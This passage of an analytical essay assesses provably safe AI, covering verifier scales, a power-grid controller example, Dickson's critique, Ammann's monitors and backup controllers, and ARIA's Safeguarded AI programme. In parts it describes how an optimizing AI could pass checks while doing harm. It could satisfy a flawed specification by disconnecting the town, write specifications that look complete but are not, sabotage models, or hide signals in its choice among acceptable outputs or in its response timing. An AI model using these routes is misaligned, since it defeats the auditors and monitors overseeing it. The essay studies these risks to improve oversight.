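| 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognize human concepts | The logic, but not the networks |
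| 5 | Machine-written rules assembled from smaller parts | Every part |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | People write the rules |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | No audit named |

The verifier scale runs from 0, for no guarantee, to 10. Levels 1 to 3 are kinds of testing, and levels 4 and 5 are fuzzing. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever, and level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered at any time. At level 9, the verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which a formal proof can bring down to zero relative to the world model. Level 10 is the same, but with a proof short enough for people to understand and check.

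Only level 10 requires a legible proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that a formal proof doesn't need to be legible. People can trust a proof checker of a few hundred lines instead. Nearly all of the human work therefore falls on the world model and the specification, especially at level 3 of the world-model scale and level 5 of the specification scale.

Nobody could confirm that a specification has reached level 7, the top of the specification scale, where the outcomes it accepts are exactly the ones people want. A world model can reach level 5, but only for properties that don't depend on the world, such as whether a list is in order.

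### Why nobody would need to read the output

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can safely use the work of an AI they neither understand nor trust. Even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem, and a proof is easy to check. Under their plan, AI may discover the algorithm and write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. People specify what the code must do, and AI helps them find missing requirements.

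Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, concedes that both the code and the proof will be too long to read. He says this doesn't matter, since 300 lines of Python can check the proof. In his team's tests, people wrote a specification, and AI models produced code with a valid proof 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% of the time in Lean. Those rates are a year old and were already rising. They affect the number of attempts needed more than safety, because the checker rejects every failed attempt.

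If this works, people wouldn't need to be able to follow a model's code. Developers could avoid the legibility tax, and a program as strange as Thompson's circuit would be acceptable if it came with a proof. People would still depend on the checker, which can fail, as Lean's bug of July 2026 shows, but it's harder to be sure that the statement being proved is the right one.

### A controller for a small power grid

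Suppose a town gets electricity from a local gas plant and two power lines, each of which can safely carry 100 megawatts. An AI writes a program to control the plant and the switches. The program has 50,000 lines that nobody can follow, and it comes with a million-line proof.

The auditors read a short document that gives the limit on each line. It states that the town will always need between 120 and 160 megawatts and that either line may fail, but not both at once. The specification requires that neither line ever carry more than 100 megawatts.

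The machine checks that the program meets this requirement for every level of demand and every failure the model allows. If demand is d and the plant supplies g, the two lines together carry d − g. When one line fails, the other has to carry the full d − g, so at the highest demand, 160 − g must be at most 100. A program that always keeps the plant running at 60 megawatts or more therefore passes. The AI's program may use a much cleverer method, which the auditors don't need to know.

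But a program can also pass by disconnecting the whole town, since a line that carries nothing is never overloaded. This is the grid's version of the sorting program that returns an empty list. Each of the following faults would let a bad program through with a valid proof:

| Fault | What the auditors approved | What a program could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omitted harm | Lines must stay within their limits | Disconnect everyone |
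| Wrong definition | The town must also get 99% of the power it demands, where "demand" means what connected customers draw | Disconnect all but one street and supply that street fully |
| Wrong world model | Lines never fail | Leave the plant off, so that one fallen tree puts up to 160 megawatts on the other line |

The auditors can fix the definition by counting the power that customers would draw if they were all connected. Nobody can measure that directly once some of them are disconnected, so the world model has to estimate it, which makes the model longer. Even with this fix, the program could save 1% of 160 megawatts, or 1.6 megawatts, by cutting off a hospital.

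Most engineers would think of the hospital. They would also think of the fallen tree, because grid operators have plenty of experience with failed lines. That experience makes the grid a fairly good case for this approach, much as detector physicists' list of noise sources helped them catch an omission.

### Does the audited part stay small?

The seL4 kernel is the usual example of what formal verification can achieve. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. When its developers finished the proof in 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof, and a specification of roughly 5,000 lines.

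The seL4 specification is only 2.5% as long as the proof but more than half as long as the code, so someone who reads it instead of the code saves less than half of the reading. The specification also leaves out many details of how the kernel works, and the developers can rewrite the code without changing it. Still, seL4 saves far less reading than Flyspeck, where a reviewer could read one inequality instead of half a million lines.

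A kernel is also a closed system. It answers a fixed list of requests from other programs, and its designers chose what each request should do. However, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would prove the hardware safe too, which requires a model of the chip and of what an attacker could do to it.

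A specification of acceptable effects on the world has no natural boundary like the kernel's list of requests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler substitute may match our judgment in ordinary cases but fail when a strong optimizer searches for ways to satisfy it, so the specification may have to be very accurate.

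Dalrymple and colleagues have a good argument that a world model can be simpler than the system it helps to check. The rules of chess are much shorter than any description of how to play well. Similarly, the equations for two power lines fit on a page, however complicated the controller is.

The argument doesn't extend to people, since an accurate model of human behavior would itself be as capable as a general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model instead list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier show that the output is safe in every case. That keeps the model short, but a driving system that allows for everything a pedestrian might do might never drive at all. The audited part can therefore stay small in an open setting if people accept a system that won't do many useful things.

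### The case against guarantees about the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson accepts that formal proofs work for software but argues that, at least in the near term, they won't give strong guarantees about the AI threats people worry about most.

His best example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the lander fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes around 20% of the risk to software. If verification had removed every software failure, the failure rate would have fallen only from about 50% to 40%.

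He then asks what it would take to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. The proof would require simulating the sequence's effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple one. Simulating a body would also require an accurate description of its starting state. Google researchers took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about a billion terabytes.

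Dickson also argues that if it were practical to prove a drone can't crash, somebody would probably have done it already, because such a proof would be enormously valuable even without any concern about AI. Companies have spent millions trying to make self-driving cars safe, and the cars still don't come with a guarantee of safety.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that people don't know what much of human RNA does, and that proving a sequence safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

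The argument about DNA in Dickson's essay is weaker than it looks. One reader objects that nobody proposed simulating whole bodies, only asking narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesizer can make certain known pathogens. In Steve Omohundro's still narrower version, a board of experts lists the permitted sequences, and the proof shows only that the machine can't make any others. An auditor can read that specification in a minute, but all the biological judgment now goes into drawing up the list, which the experts have to do without a proof for each sequence.

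### Cautious models and backup controllers

Nora Ammann, who contributed to the original paper, replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that a guarantee covers only the model, but argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, someone can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without knowing the exact temperature, and that may be enough for safety.

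A more cautious model makes M(x) larger, so M(x) is more likely to include what really happens, but M(x) ⊆ A becomes harder to prove. If the grid's auditors raise the model's maximum demand from 160 megawatts to 200, the plant has to supply at least 100 to protect against a failed line. If it can supply only 90, no program can both meet demand and protect the lines in every case the model allows, even if the town never needs more than 160.

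This also weakens Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that proof is necessary. They infer from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. The theorem shows only that some situation consistent with the assumptions violates the property. A missing proof may mean that the system is dangerous, or only that the model allows for situations that never occur, such as 200 megawatts of demand.

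Ammann's answer on biology shows the same tradeoff. To rule out infection by a virus, she would check whether any of its proteins could help it through the outer membrane of a human cell, which means modelling a patch about 200 nanometers across. She accepts that this check would also reject some useful gene therapies. The check is far more practical than simulating a body, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions that somebody could also insert a sequence directly into a cell with a gene-editing tool. An auditor who approved Ammann's check as a test for harmless DNA would have missed that route.

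To catch errors in the model, she relies on a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what actually happens. If the town suddenly draws 170 megawatts, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup program. With this backup in place, the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the grid back to safety, which is easier than proving that the AI's controller is always safe. If it can't, the backup takes over at once.

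Guarantees over shorter periods are also more trustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, our confidence in a proof that covers n steps should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With five-minute steps and an ε of 0.1%, this lower bound is 98.8% for an hour, 75% for a day and 13% for a week.

Monitors and backups protect against a wrong world model but not against a bad specification. When the controller disconnects the town, every measurement matches the model's predictions, so the monitor does not intervene.

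Ammann also doesn't promise complete safety. She thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. These limits make her position much easier to defend, but they also leave it open to an objection from a commenter on her post, who attended the workshop where the original paper took shape. He writes that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important.

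That seems to me the most damaging criticism, and Ammann answers only part of it. She says verified software and hardware would protect power, water and transport from attack by people or AI. That would be valuable even if nobody could ever write a specification for safe conversation. But a company that sells a general-purpose assistant would still have no guarantee for most of what the assistant does.

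### When AI writes the specification too

Formal models have always taken a lot of skilled labor. Dickson doubts that AI will help enough, because he expects it to be good at finding proofs, while the hardest work is modelling and specification. He argues that if only a superhuman AI can do that work, the help will come too late.

Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up this work long before then, much as they already help programmers. She doesn't want them to take it over, because they could introduce mistakes or deliberate sabotage into the models. Experts would write the models with AI help, and people would be able to audit every part.

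That rule is sensible, but when an AI drafts the specification, auditing it is another form of output review, because the specification is also an output of the optimizer. Everything that makes solutions hard to judge can make the specification hard to judge too. If developers train the AI on auditors' approval, it may learn to write rules that look complete but aren't, as models in the reading experiment learned to argue convincingly for wrong answers.

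Errors may be harder to catch in a safety specification than in the reviewed *Annals* statements, which had a 22% error rate even though they could be compared against a published text. A rule such as "the controller must not endanger the public" has no such text to compare it against.

A capable AI might also pass on hidden information through its choice among acceptable outputs. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that no other solution meets the specification. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Without that proof, an AI that picks from 1,024 acceptable grid schedules can convey ten bits each time. If it picks one every five minutes, that is 2,880 bits a day, enough for about 360 characters of text.

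Requiring a unique solution is demanding, because the grid's specification would have to single out one schedule, perhaps the cheapest, and break every tie. One commenter asks how much economically valuable work could meet this standard, and another notes that an AI could still send signals by varying how long it takes to answer. A unique solution can also be bad if the specification leaves out the hospital.

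### Catching a bad specification

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once. In the grid example, one team could write rules about equipment while another independently wrote rules about customers. A controller would have to satisfy both, so it could disconnect the town only if neither team had thought to forbid it. Comparing independent specifications worked very well in the CLEVER audit, but when a controller must satisfy all of them, each added rule also excludes some good controllers.

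AI can help auditors find flaws in a draft specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems criticize specifications and look for cases where two versions disagree. An auditor could also ask an AI for the worst controller that would still meet the specification. If the answer were "disconnect everyone", the auditors would see the problem in a moment, even if they had missed it through weeks of reading. This seems the most promising use of a strong optimizer in an audit.

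Restricting the domain makes the specification shorter, but it may still be incomplete. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to formally specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A thief who tricks an employee out of a password has valid credentials, so the break-in wouldn't violate the specification. The proof would still rule out a large class of attacks, and people are used to handling stolen passwords in other ways. Hatfield-Dodds also likes verified tools, but says they don't replace work on AI safety, and that a plan to build them instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

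The remaining option is to keep some output review. The grid's operators can't read the program or its proof, but they could read a list of its actions, such as which switches it opens and which customers lose power. Anyone who saw the whole town on that list would reject the controller. So reviewers can catch a harm the specification omitted without understanding the whole output, as long as they can understand its effects.

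The list has to be accurate, and the verifier can help check it. The AI could be required to prove a plain statement about its program, such as that it never disconnects the hospital. For a controller that acts every second, operators could review simulated days before switching it on and unusual actions afterwards. This would take some time, and perhaps reduce performance if the AI has to choose actions that are easy to describe. It would not reveal harms that appear years later or far away, such as the damage from refrigerants.

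I would want all of these checks for a power grid, where they are practical and each catches some faults that the others miss. They help less in an open setting, where auditors don't know which effects to list.

### ARIA's narrower target

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple set up at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. An early version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Technical Area 1 was to build a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proof certificates. Technical Area 2 was to include a team to develop the AI capabilities the system needed.

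ARIA dropped the planned funding for that team shortly before applications closed and put more effort into the first area instead. ARIA (2025) explains that the programme would probably have selected nobody, and that many of the capabilities now seemed likely to arrive soon without its help. That decision fits the rest of the evidence, in which AI has become good at proofs faster than people have at stating what to prove.

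Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as programme director and written a second version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA says the programme is shifting towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is now funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. According to ARIA, the targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Another call for proposals is open. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and expects to fund only a few.

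These projects have more in common with seL4 than with a specification of acceptable effects on the world. People designed the systems and can say fairly precisely what they should do, so an audit has the best chance of working here. Success would make widely used software much safer, but it would not show whether auditors could approve a model of a town, let alone one of everything a general-purpose AI might affect.
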